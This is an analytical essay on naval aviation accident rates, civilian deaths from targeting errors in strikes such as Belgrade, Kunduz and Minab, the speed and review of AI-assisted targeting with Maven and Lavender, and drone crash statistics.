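The ships' staffs had as much to learn as the pilots. Off Korea in 1950, one carrier group tried to move 64 Panther jets from a departing carrier to its replacement, but the planners did not allow enough for how soon the jets would run out of fuel. Bad weather had closed the airfields ashore, so the pilots had to land on decks pitching in heavy seas, and they wrecked many aircraft.

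Naval aviation, including the Marine Corps, lost 776 aircraft and 535 crew in 1954. Between 1949 and 1988 it lost almost 12,000 aircraft and more than 8,500 crew, mostly in accidents. Rubel, a former naval aviator, blames much of this on the difficulties of jets, although his totals also include helicopters, trainers and patrol planes. He ends the period in 1988 because, by his account, the Navy's mishap rate came down to the Air Force's that year.

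Rubel treats that parity as the end of the transition because he regards the mishap rate as an overall indicator of how well an organization has adopted a technology. The mishap rate is a reasonable way to date the transition, but using it to measure organizational capacity would be circular.

### Why the published accident rates disagree

Published accident rates for the mid-1950s range from about 18 to about 55 per 100,000 flight hours, mostly because the sources count different things. For 1954, Dunn gives almost 55 major mishaps per 100,000 hours, which agrees with Rubel's "well above fifty". Alkov (1987), in *Human Error Mishap Causation in Naval Aviation*, gives almost 18 for the same year, but he counts only destroyed aircraft. Dunn's figure would also include a plane that crashed and returned to service after major repairs.

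Arithmetic supports this explanation. If 776 destroyed aircraft amounted to 18 per 100,000 flight hours, the Navy and Marines flew about 4.3 million hours in 1954. At 55 major mishaps per 100,000 hours, they would have had nearly 2,400, about a third of which destroyed an aircraft. If those 776 losses had been the only major mishaps, the same rate would mean the two services flew only 1.4 million hours.

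Figures for 1957 imply a similar amount of flying. The Christian Science Monitor's *How US Navy tries to stem air crash rate* gives 1.4 aircraft lost per 100,000 hours that year and 0.5 in 1979. The unit should almost certainly be 10,000 hours, which the same article uses for the Navy's accident rate. At the corrected rate, the 613 aircraft that Dunn counts as destroyed in the year before the training reforms imply about 4.4 million flight hours.

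The remaining figure, 38.18, is the rate for a later date, July 1955, according to *1955-1965*, a retrospective by the Navy's aviation safety magazine, Approach. The magazine calls it a Class A rate, but it fits the series for major accidents.

| Period | Major accidents per 100,000 hours | Aircraft destroyed per 100,000 hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 83.3 | 41 (calculated) | Naval Safety Command |
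| 1953 | 51.2 | | Naval Safety Command |
| 1954 | almost 55 | almost 18 | Dunn; Alkov |
| July 1955 | 38.2 | | Approach |
| Fiscal 1956 | 33.5 | | Dunn |
| 1957 | about 25 (calculated) | 14 (corrected) | Dunn; The Christian Science Monitor |
| 1979 | | 5 (corrected) | The Christian Science Monitor |
| 1987 | | 3.5 | Alkov |

The difference in definitions also affects comparisons with the present. The damage threshold for a Class A mishap is now $2.5 million, according to Military Times' *US Navy reported 61 accidental deaths in fiscal 2025* (2026). The older series evidently included many less serious crashes, because in 1945 it contained twice as many mishaps as destroyed aircraft. Comparing the mishap rate of 55 in 1954 with about one today therefore probably exaggerates the improvement. Even so, the rate at which the Navy destroyed aircraft in mishaps fell by four-fifths between 1954 and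 1987.

### A small safety office and an independent culture

Accidents also increased in the Air Force during the early jet years. In response, it created a Flight Safety Directorate with 525 people and punished crews whom investigators found at fault. The Navy's first safety agency had 25 people. In the Pentagon, a branch of six officers reviewed accidents, kept files on the pilots involved and sent out bulletins and posters, according to Pritzker Military Museum and Library's *Vice Admiral Robert Dunn transcript*. The Navy was slow to borrow from the Air Force. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Gear Up, Mishaps Down*, a review of Dunn's later book, attributes this to a "not invented here" culture.

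The Navy had always given individual officers wide discretion, and its aviators were proud of flying by instinct. Each squadron set its own procedures, which often changed with the commander. A pilot new to an aircraft might read its handbook, find the controls blindfolded, be told how to start the engine, and then take off. This had worked well enough with propeller planes, whose cockpits and handling were similar, but it was a poor way to learn to fly jets.

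Older pilots often had the most trouble. The Navy brought senior aviators from land-based patrol planes into squadrons flying the A-3 Skywarrior, a large carrier jet. A series of accidents then led the commander of the Sixth Fleet to ask for only carrier-trained pilots. Rubel thinks aviators were more reluctant to give up the old skills that had marked them as good pilots than to learn new ones. Horowitz gives a similar explanation for why old organizations resist change.

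An outsider could have counted the two safety staffs at the time, so their size is a rare measure of capacity that does not depend on the accidents. The comparison is still weak because Rubel does not give the Air Force's accident rate for the 1950s. Air Force pilots also did not have to land on ships, so the Navy's rate might have been higher than the Air Force's even with 525 safety staff.

### Flatley, replacement squadrons and NATOPS

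In 1953 Captain James Flatley took charge of the Navy's safety center. That year a Marine transport plane crashed into trees after taking off from Whiting Field in Florida, killing 45 of the 48 people aboard, most of them student officers. The investigators did not determine a cause. Flatley was dissatisfied with their work and sent the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, a 64-page letter on naval aviation safety, which became known as the Flatley report. The changes that followed included formal courses for squadron safety officers, better accident investigation and specially trained doctors.

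The safety center also ran Anymouse, a system for anonymous reports of near accidents. Anonymity made it easier for aviators to admit mistakes. The system received more than 400 reports in its first two years. One described a small explosion in an oxygen mask, a problem that had been blamed on maintenance crews. An investigation traced it to a design fault. The contractor had altered a microphone socket, which allowed the plug to go in the wrong way.

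In 1958 the Navy set up replacement air groups, one on each coast, to train pilots on an aircraft before they joined a seagoing squadron. Previously, pilots had learned the aircraft in the squadron itself. Under the new system, they went through instrument school, classroom lessons and a simulator course before flying the aircraft, with an instructor aboard if it had a second seat. The groups also trained mechanics. Much of this revived a practice from the Second World War, when pilots went through Advanced Carrier Training Groups before joining a carrier. The Navy had dropped that practice soon after the war.

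Instructors from the two coasts compared notes and found that they taught different methods. In a story that Dunn calls perhaps apocryphal, pilots on one coast landed the A-4 attack jet with its speed brakes out, and pilots on the other landed it with them in. Vice Admiral Robert Pirie, who oversaw naval aviation from the Pentagon, decided that there must be one best way to do each thing and that the people flying the aircraft should work it out.

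The result was the Naval Aviation Training and Operations Procedures Standardization program, or NATOPS, which the Navy adopted in May 1961. Lieutenants and lieutenant commanders from the fleet wrote the manuals, and commanders up the chain had to agree on each one. Any reader could propose a change. Within a year the Navy had issued manuals for 47 aircraft, and evaluators were visiting squadrons to check that crews followed them. The first evaluators had taken the Air Force's course. Some aviators complained that standard procedures would stop pilots from thinking for themselves in an emergency, but Dunn sees no sign that initiative declined.

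NATOPS let the people who knew the aircraft best write the procedures and later correct them, so it added to the Navy's ability to change as well as to its manuals.

### How much the reforms contributed

Dunn reports that the major-mishap rate fell by more than half between the start of 1958 and the end of 1963. He credits many causes but considers the replacement groups and NATOPS central. Squadrons were then flying some of the most difficult jets the Navy ever bought, so easier aircraft cannot explain the improvement. One of those jets was the F-8 Crusader. By Rubel's count, 1,106 of the 1,261 built had mishaps.

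The best evidence for the new training is a study from the replacement groups' first year, which Dunn quotes from the Navy's safety magazine. It covered pilots flying six types of jet in fiscal 1959. Among pilots trained by the replacement groups, 1 in 24 had an accident in which pilot error played a part, compared with 1 in 9 of those trained by the squadrons. Both sets of pilots flew the same types in the same year, so differences in aircraft design are unlikely to explain the gap.

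The study has weaknesses. The Navy did not assign pilots to the two kinds of training at random, and the magazine had an interest in the reform's success. The replacement-trained pilots were still joining the fleet during the year, so many had less time to have an accident. Even if training caused the whole difference, it would have reduced these accidents by about 62 percent. Alkov attributes slightly less than half of mishaps to pilot error, so the total would have fallen by about 30 percent. That is a large effect, but much of the improvement would still have come from better procedures, maintenance and equipment.

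Timing is a more serious problem, because the rate had already fallen from almost 55 in 1954 to 33.5 in fiscal 1956 and about 25 in 1957, before the first replacement group opened. Flatley's changes came at the right time and may have helped, but new equipment also reached the carriers in that period. The end of the Korean War in July 1953 is not an obvious cause, because the rate was higher in 1954 than in 1953.

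That equipment came from Britain. An angled flight deck let a pilot who missed the arresting wires fly off again instead of running into the aircraft parked ahead. The steam catapult could launch heavier jets, and a mirror system showed pilots whether they were on the right landing path. A Navy pilot first landed with the mirror in August 1955, so it could not have contributed to the fall to 38 by that July. Angled decks may have contributed more, but Dunn says that about 80 percent of naval flying did not involve carriers.

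Carrier flying was much more dangerous than other naval flying, so it could have caused more than its share of accidents. To cause half of them with a fifth of the flight hours, it would have needed an accident rate four times that of other flying. Even then, the new equipment would have had to prevent every carrier accident to cut the total in half. Angled decks and mirrors surely helped, but they cannot explain most of the improvement on their own.

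Navy leaders also chose to order jets into production before testing was complete, because they feared Soviet jet bombers and were competing with the Air Force for the nuclear mission. Twenty-two Navy fighter types first flew between 1945 and 1959, and only five in the next 46 years. Dunn showed in his talk that safety improved as the number of new aircraft types fell. A squadron that keeps the same aircraft for longer has more time to learn its faults, even if its training is no better. This pattern fits the view that haste causes accidents, but both trends ran for decades, so the match could be a coincidence.

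The F/A-18 Hornet is the best evidence that technology reduced the Navy's aircraft losses, but it arrived too late to have caused most of the long decline. Rubel argues that the Navy did not really overcome the problems of engine reliability, slow engine response and awkward cockpit design until the Hornet arrived in 1983, five years before the date he gives for parity with the Air Force. But losses had already fallen from about 18 aircraft per 100,000 hours in 1954 to about 5 in 1979.

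It may have helped close the final gap, if the gap did close. The Air Force's rate for all Class A mishaps was 2.8 in fiscal 1975 and 1.44 in 1995, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flying Safety*. Alkov's figure of 3.5 naval aircraft destroyed per 100,000 hours in 1987 is hard to reconcile with the Navy matching the Air Force's rate one year later. The Navy's rate was again well above the Air Force's in 2006.

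The American military's overall Class A mishap rate fell from about 4.3 to 1.5 in the twenty years after 1975, according to GAO's *Military Aircraft Safety* (1996). A reform within one service cannot explain an improvement across all of them, and between 1977 and 1992 naval mishaps from mechanical and environmental causes declined faster than those from human error. Better aircraft are therefore a more likely explanation for this later period than for 1958–63, when the Navy was changing how it trained people to fly aircraft that left little room for error.

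### Observers on carrier decks in the 1980s

When the Berkeley researchers behind high-reliability theory went to sea in the 1980s, carriers were already their leading example of dangerous work done well. Rochlin and colleagues were struck by how inexperienced the crews were. About half the officers left a ship each year, and almost the entire crew changed about every 40 months. The number of experienced operators would have been a poor predictor of a ship's performance.

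The researchers attributed the good performance to constant training. Nearly everyone aboard was learning one job while teaching another, and long-serving petty officers carried knowledge from ship to ship. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had a duty to halt flight operations if he saw danger. His superiors might question his judgment afterward, but they did not punish him for being wrong.

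The manuals contained only part of what the crew needed to know. Rochlin and colleagues called NATOPS and similar guidance a book of historical errors, which covered what to avoid but not how to make the whole ship work. Crews learned how to do that at sea during workups, the months of practice before a deployment. A force that bought a weapon with its manuals would presumably still have to learn what the manuals leave out.

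On one carrier, the Navy shortened the workup by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise and got through it, but the researchers noticed higher risks to people and equipment. This is unusually direct evidence about capacity, because the ship and crew stayed the same while the practice time changed. But it is a single case, and the researchers judged the risk by eye rather than measuring it.

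Ding's objection about peacetime research applies here because a commander at war may have to launch aircraft in conditions that would cancel an exercise. A safe flight deck also did not guarantee safe flying. In 1987, the year the carrier study appeared, Alkov reported a recent increase in pilot error in naval aviation and listed poor crew coordination and breaches of flight discipline among the usual reasons.

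### The rise in serious mishaps in 2025

According to Naval Safety Command (2026), the Navy had 11 Class A flight mishaps in fiscal 2025, or 1.46 per 100,000 flight hours, compared with ten-year averages of 8.2 mishaps and 1.00 per 100,000 hours. The 2025 rate was the highest in 11 years (Everstine, 2025). The rate remained high in fiscal 2026, with nine mishaps by August 25, or 1.36 per 100,000 hours. These figures cover crewed aircraft and exclude the Marine Corps.

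Luck could account for some of this. If the underlying rate had stayed at 1.00, the Navy would still have had 11 or more mishaps in about one year in seven, given the hours it flew in 2025. The chance of at least 20 across both periods would be about 8 percent. The Navy had a similar spike when Class A mishaps rose from four in fiscal 2013 to 14 the next year, as Bacon reported in *Navy safety boss grapples with '14 spike in aviation mishaps*. The rate later came down. Also, an accident that would once have fallen below the Class A threshold can exceed it when prices for aircraft parts rise, as Flying's *Naval Flight Mishaps On The Rise* noted about an earlier increase.

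If the rise in accidents is real, the pace of operations is a strong alternative explanation to declining capacity. Several of the 2025 accidents happened aboard the carrier Harry S. Truman during combat operations in the Red Sea, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight*. Earlier in the same deployment, the cruiser Gettysburg had shot down one of the Truman's fighters. By contrast, the Air Force's 2025 total of Class A mishaps was its lowest in a decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine 'Concerning' Rise in Incidents* (2026). That counts against causes common to all the services and is consistent with either strain on the Navy in particular or a decline in its training.

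Dunn had warned of such a decline years earlier. In his talk, he said pilots back from deployment were flying four hours a month or less, too little to stay proficient in a fast jet, and he called this probably naval aviation's biggest problem. But mishaps did not rise soon afterward. The Navy had only seven Class A flight mishaps in fiscal 2018 and five in 2019. To separate the effects of lost proficiency from those of combat strain, an investigator would need to compare the recent flight hours of the crews who had accidents in 2025 with those of crews on the same ships who did not.

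## Precision weapons and errors in choosing targets

The Navy's mishap rates exclude combat, where the aircraft, crew and bomb can all perform as intended and still kill the wrong people. Guided weapons made such accidents more noticeable by reducing misses. Bomber crews in the Second World War often missed by hundreds of meters, while a modern satellite-guided bomb usually lands within a few meters of its programmed coordinates. Most of the serious mistakes that remain are in the coordinates, the intelligence behind them, the target lists and the procedures for checking them.

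Weapons engineers separate delivery error, the distance between the aim point and the impact, from target location error, the distance between the aim point and the real target. If the two are independent, the typical total error is roughly the square root of the sum of their squares. If the location error is 30 meters, an unguided bomb with a delivery error of 100 meters has a total error of √(100² + 30²), or about 104 meters. A guided bomb with a delivery error of 5 meters has a total error of about 30 meters. Nearly all of that comes from the location error, so reducing the total much further would require locating the target more accurately, for example with a better map.

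This formula doesn't apply to misidentified targets. If an analyst picks the wrong building, a more accurate weapon only makes a direct hit on that building more likely.

Targeting errors can also become a larger share of all errors even if forces get no worse at choosing targets. If 1,000 strikes include 90 misses and 10 wrong targets, for example, wrong targets are a tenth of the errors. With guidance that prevents 85 of the misses, the same 10 wrong targets would be two-thirds of the remaining errors.

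### Belgrade, Kandahar and Kunduz

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The bombs hit their aim points, but the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that bought and supplied arms. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the mistake to the House intelligence committee that July. A CIA officer had the agency's street address but not its exact location, so he estimated it from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets. Soldiers use such methods to navigate on land, but Tenet said they were unsuitable for aiming bombs.

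The embassy had moved a few years earlier, and neither the maps nor the military and intelligence databases showed its new site, so reviewers who checked the proposed target against those databases found no conflict. One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the right one and telephoned military staff in Europe, but the strike went ahead. China rejected the American explanation.

The officer's method would have pointed to the wrong building even if the outdated map, which people usually blame, had been current. A current map might still have stopped the strike. The failure was mainly one of bureaucratic capacity. Adding reviewers would not have fixed it, because anyone who consulted the same databases would have approved the target, but more staff to keep the databases current might have been enough to prevent the error. Tenet said this work had suffered as the agencies spread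 their people thin. The CIA also had little practice, since this was the only target in the campaign that it had developed alone.

On December 5, 2001, an American air controller near Kandahar, Afghanistan, used a handheld GPS receiver to work out the coordinates of a Taliban position. Vernon Loeb reported in The Washington Post in March 2002 that the controller changed the receiver's battery before passing the coordinates to a B-52 crew. The receiver restarted showing its own position, and he gave the crew those coordinates instead. The crew's 2,000-pound bomb killed three American soldiers and at least five of their Afghan allies. Loeb's source, an unnamed defense official, called it a training problem. This explanation is less certain than the findings on Belgrade and Kunduz, which officials presented publicly.

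If the account is right, better training could have prevented the deaths, because the receiver worked as designed and the controller did not know how it would behave. But a tired soldier under fire can forget his training. A receiver that showed a blank screen after a restart would have protected untrained users too, which supports Ding's argument that many such accidents begin in design. Requiring someone to compare the target's coordinates with the unit's own position would probably also have worked. Because all three remedies are plausible, the case can't show that training was the decisive one.

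The Kunduz attack involved a longer chain of failures. On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in the Afghan city of Kunduz and killed 42 people. US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the Middle East and Afghanistan, published a redacted report of its investigation in April 2016. The crew had taken off early, without a full briefing or the no-strike list of protected sites, and a failed data link kept headquarters from sending updates. The crew widened their orbit because they thought someone had fired a missile at them. When they entered the target's coordinates, their sensors pointed to an open field, so they searched nearby for a building that matched the description they had received and settled on the hospital.

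Shortly before firing, the crew passed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had a no-strike list that included the hospital, but they did not realize that the coordinates matched it. The attack lasted about half an hour, although the charity's staff reached the military by telephone during it.

The list was already correct in Kunduz, so a better one would not have helped. The crew and headquarters lacked a practiced routine for stopping when the coordinates and the description disagreed. More training in that routine might have been enough, but so might a working data link or software that compared every target with the list. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, also named fatigue and the high pace of operations as contributing causes. The case therefore supports two of the rival explanations, faulty equipment and operational pressure, as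 well as a lack of capacity.

All three cases come from the armed forces of one rich country with long experience of precision weapons. They show that a force with high overall capacity can still have a fatal gap in one office or crew. Like Sagan's near misses, they can't show whether less capable forces do worse.

### Maven and the time available for review

The US military now uses the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, to find and process targets much faster. Maven is a decision-support system, so it falls outside Directive 3000.09. It analyzes data from satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports to identify possible targets, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Image-recognition software has done most of this work. Air Force Times reported that Maven has also used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to rank targets by strategic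 importance and draft a legal justification for each strike.

People are then supposed to examine the result. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, summarize the military's targeting doctrine. Before a commander approves a strike, the doctrine calls for positive identification of the target, an estimate of civilian harm weighed against military necessity, and a legal review. Target vetting, a further step that checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

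Steckler reports that, according to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, image recognition raised the number of targets processed each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. These figures describe how many targets the system can process, not how many were struck. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war against Iran, an average of 342 a day, with more than 1,000 on the first day.

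A simple calculation shows how processing speed could affect review. The time available for each target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each one works, divided by the number of targets. The table assumes 50 reviewers, a number invented for illustration, who each spend 12 hours a day solely on review.

| Targets a day | Reviewer-minutes available | Minutes per target |
|---|---|---|
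| 100 | 36,000 | 360 |
| 1,000 | 36,000 | 36 |
| 5,000 | 36,000 | 7.2 |

If different people handle identification, the estimate of civilian harm and the legal review, each person would have an average of 2.4 minutes per target at the highest speed. The force would need 2,500 reviewers to keep the original six hours per target at that speed. According to Kane and Chaudhry, intelligence officials have a still higher goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Keeping up that rate around the clock would leave 1.5 minutes per target for all three checks together.

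Less time doesn't necessarily mean worse review. Staff may have examined many of the targets before the war, and software can take over clerical work that used to fill much of the six hours. An isolated radar station also needs less attention than a building in a town. But the average leaves little time for hard cases unless someone separates them from the easy ones. At a congressional hearing in September, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

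In the latest public accuracy figures, from 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent, Kane and Chaudhry report. At those rates, reviewers would have 400 errors to catch per 1,000 objects from Maven and 160 from analysts. Identifying an object is only an early step toward a strike, and the figures predate both the war and the improvements since. Kane and Chaudhry argue that nobody inside or outside the program can say how many of Maven's identifications in Iran were correct. If so, commanders cannot know how much review Maven's output needs. The Pentagon has meanwhile cut its independent test staff. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people often accept a machine's wrong answer even when they have evidence against it.

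### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Other reports put the death toll as high as about 180. The research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks, as ProPublica reported. An early American military assessment also found the United States at fault.

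Outsiders still know the causes mainly through leaks. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to KEYT, and an official blamed the later delay on a need to examine failures that went back years. In May, the head of Central Command said the investigation was nearly finished (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released the findings in late November.

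Most accounts agree that the intelligence was old. The school had once been part of an adjacent Revolutionary Guard navy base. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Officers at Central Command produced the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Futurism.

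An analyst recorded the change in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to Los Angeles Times reporting summarized by The Decoder. People reviewed the building several times afterward, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

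Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, examined satellite images of the damage and called the strikes "picture perfect," TribLive reported. He thought the military had most likely misidentified the target. As in Belgrade 27 years earlier, the weapons worked but the information was wrong. In Belgrade, though, the databases did not contain the embassy's new location. Minab was more like Kunduz, because one part of the intelligence system held the correct information but another part didn't use it.

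AI's part in the strike is less certain. Central Command was using Maven at an unprecedented scale that day, but the public evidence doesn't show whether the software proposed, ranked or checked the school as a target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blame human analysts for missing changes in satellite pictures and publicly available information. They think AI probably wouldn't have made that mistake. Kane and Chaudhry likewise see broad failures in the targeting system rather than a distinct AI error. But according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the unreleased investigation cites overreliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery.

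These accounts can all be true. People could have made the original mistake years earlier, and their successors could have skipped a check in 2026 because the software's output looked complete. The published investigation would need to show who or what put the school on that day's strike list and how long the reviewers spent on it.

The pace of operations cannot fully explain the mistake, because the military had about ten years to correct the entry, though speed may have removed the last chance to catch it. Several reports say officials had been warned that the intelligence was out of date. If so, the strike was partly a result of leaders' choices. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip target vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted this target.

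The evidence of a lack of capacity is still strong. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the same newspaper that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. The auditors' warning also came before the strike. But the delay in replacing the database was also a failure of acquisition, and a single strike cannot show how often the same weaknesses lead to deaths.

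Whether Minab counts as an accident also depends on what the commanders knew. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the strike may have been a war crime (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). Its members judged that leaving the target data out of date was something worse than negligence. The State Department dismissed their report as not credible. President Trump had said in June that "nobody did that on purpose."

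### Cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian deaths. It placed specialists in military headquarters to help planners understand where civilians were and to learn from past mistakes. Congress had also created an office to help prevent mistaken attacks on civilians. Defense Secretary Hegseth sharply reduced that office soon after he took over in 2025, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one, according to Zhang's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (2026). The Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work, according to Turse's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

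The special office was reduced before the strike, so the reduction can serve as an advance measure of capacity. But the wrong entry for the school had also remained uncorrected during the years when these teams had more people. Restoring the nine lost posts at Central Command might have made it more likely that someone would notice the error, but it would not have connected the analyst's note to the target database. On a day with 1,000 targets, even ten people would have had 100 each. The cuts probably matter more for learning, because the remaining staff have less time to study one strike before planners prepare the next.

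Comparing commands could provide a better test. If some American commands lost most of their civilian-harm staff and others kept theirs, researchers could compare mistaken strikes per 1,000 targets before and after the cuts. They would need complete records from each command, and scrapping a records database makes these harder to assemble.

### Lavender and a chosen error rate

In Belgrade, Kandahar and Kunduz, the people involved believed they were attacking the right target. Reports about Israel's Lavender system instead describe commanders who expected a certain proportion of the targets to be wrong and went ahead anyway. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software scored people in Gaza on how closely they resembled known militants, and commanders could change the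 score above which a person became a target. Lowering it produced more targets and more mistakes.

Lavender marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants, according to the investigation. Officers estimated an error rate of 10 percent after checking a sample, and their superiors then approved wide use of the lists. If the rate held for the whole group, the software wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Human reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days.

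The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Outsiders have not been able to inspect the system. The magazine's six sources are anonymous, but their accounts are detailed, and the military's denial did not include its own error rate or review time.

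If the officers are right, more organizational capacity would not have solved the problem. An unusually skilled intelligence service had built the software, measured its errors and decided to accept them. Training the reviewers would have changed little while their superiors expected a decision in 20 seconds. The deaths of wrongly marked people are also hard to classify as accidents or misuse, because commanders foresaw such deaths and had approved the procedure that caused them. Of the rival explanations, a choice of speed over safety fits best.

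### Whether precision and AI reduce civilian harm

Defenders of precision weapons can cite NATO's 78-day Kosovo campaign. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths in 90 incidents, including the attack on the embassy. NATO flew roughly 10,500 strike sorties, so about one civilian died for every 21 sorties. A similar campaign with only unguided bombs would almost certainly have killed more people, but how many more is unknown because no such campaign took place against the same targets.

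Afghanistan provides stronger evidence, though mostly about organization rather than technology. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, then commander of international forces there, issued a directive that restricted air strikes on homes. According to the United Nations mission in Afghanistan, air attacks by international and Afghan government forces killed 359 civilians in 2009 and 171 in 2010. The number of foreign troops rose over the same period, and the aircraft and bombs were much the same. Total civilian deaths caused by these forces also fell, from 596 to 440, so the harm did not simply move from air strikes to ground combat. However, the decline had begun before the directive, and the directive reflected a commander's choice to accept fewer strikes as well as a change in doctrine.

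Reducing deaths per strike may not reduce total deaths. If better weapons and software halve the deaths per strike but also let a commander carry out ten times as many strikes, deaths rise fivefold. The result would be different if the extra strikes replaced artillery fire or an assault on a city. Comparisons of civilian harm therefore need to cover whole campaigns.

Most of the evidence that AI can help concerns particular mistakes it might catch. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing military databases with public services such as Google Maps and having a person examine any discrepancy. Such a check could have flagged the Minab school if public sources marked it. A similar comparison with the no-strike list could have stopped the attack in Kunduz, where the crew had passed the coordinates to a headquarters that held the list. Comparing the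 databases the reviewers used would not have caught the error in Belgrade, because none of them had the embassy in the right place.

Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterward, whether a human or a machine made the decision. He also said that militaries rarely ask companies for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

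## Crash statistics for remotely piloted aircraft

Armed forces seldom publish how often they strike the wrong target, but the US military has recorded the serious crashes and flight hours of its large drones since the 1990s. No other uncrewed weapon has such a good statistical record. The best-documented aircraft are the Air Force's Predator, a one-ton propeller plane that could carry Hellfire missiles, and its larger successor, the Reaper. A pilot on the ground flies the aircraft while a sensor operator controls the cameras. The Army has flown the Gray Eagle, a relative of the Predator that it first called the Sky Warrior, and the Shadow, a 375-pound reconnaissance drone.

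### How the accident rates fell

The Predator had 13.7 Class A mishaps, the most serious kind, per 100,000 flight hours during its first dozen years, and 4.79 from 2009 to 2013. Both figures come from The Washington Post's *War zones*, a 2014 investigation that drew on more than 50,000 pages of accident reports and other military records. The table adds figures from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*, Air Force Times (2018) and Air Force Times (2024).

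| Air Force drones | Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Predator, first dozen years | 13.7 | The Washington Post |
| Predator, 2009–2013 | 4.79 | The Washington Post |
| Reaper, 2009–2013 | 3.17 | The Washington Post |
| All types, fiscal 2011 | 3.8 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| All types, fiscal 2016 | 3.58 | Air Force Times |
| Reaper, fiscal 2017 | 1.4 (calculated) | Air Force Times |
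| All types, fiscal 2023 | 2.91 | Air Force Times |

Some of the decline came from replacing the Predator with the Reaper, which had fewer mishaps per flight hour. According to *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025), Air Force drones had 87 Class A mishaps in a decade. Of these, 44 happened from 2018 onward, so the other 43 happened in the two or three years before that. The Air Force retired the Predator in 2018. At the Post's rates, a fleet that divided its hours equally between Predators and Reapers would have 3.98 mishaps per 100,000 hours, and a fleet of Reapers alone would have 3.17. The change of aircraft would therefore reduce the rate by a fifth, even with no improvement in how either aircraft was flown or maintained.

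The Predator's own rate also fell, by about 65 percent, which a change of fleet cannot explain. Air Force Times linked such declines to operators' growing practice, but Ken Pascoe, an Air Force safety engineer, credited "design and system re-engineering". Both probably helped, but the Predator's annual flight hours also tripled between fiscal 2007 and 2011. The equipment, the crews and the work were all changing at once, as with the Navy's early jets, so annual totals cannot separate their effects.

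Longer flights could also have lowered the rate. If the average flight lengthens from 10 hours to 20, the fleet makes half as many takeoffs and landings per 100,000 hours. Takeoff and landing accidents per flight hour then fall by half, even if each takeoff and landing is as dangerous as before.

The number of Class A mishaps involving Air Force drones has shown no clear trend since 2018. There were three in 2018, six in each of the next three years, four in 2022, nine in 2023 and seven in 2024. The 2023 rate was the highest since 2016 and well above the 1.18 for crewed aircraft. But the seven-year average was 5.9 mishaps a year, and if neither the danger nor the flight hours had changed, nine or more would occur by chance in about one year in seven. If the drones flew as much in 2024 as in 2023, the 2024 rate was about 2.3.

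By August 2025 there had been only three more. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force had 11 Class A mishaps in 2026 by late May, its lowest rate of the decade, but that figure covers both crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

### Crashes that the rates leave out

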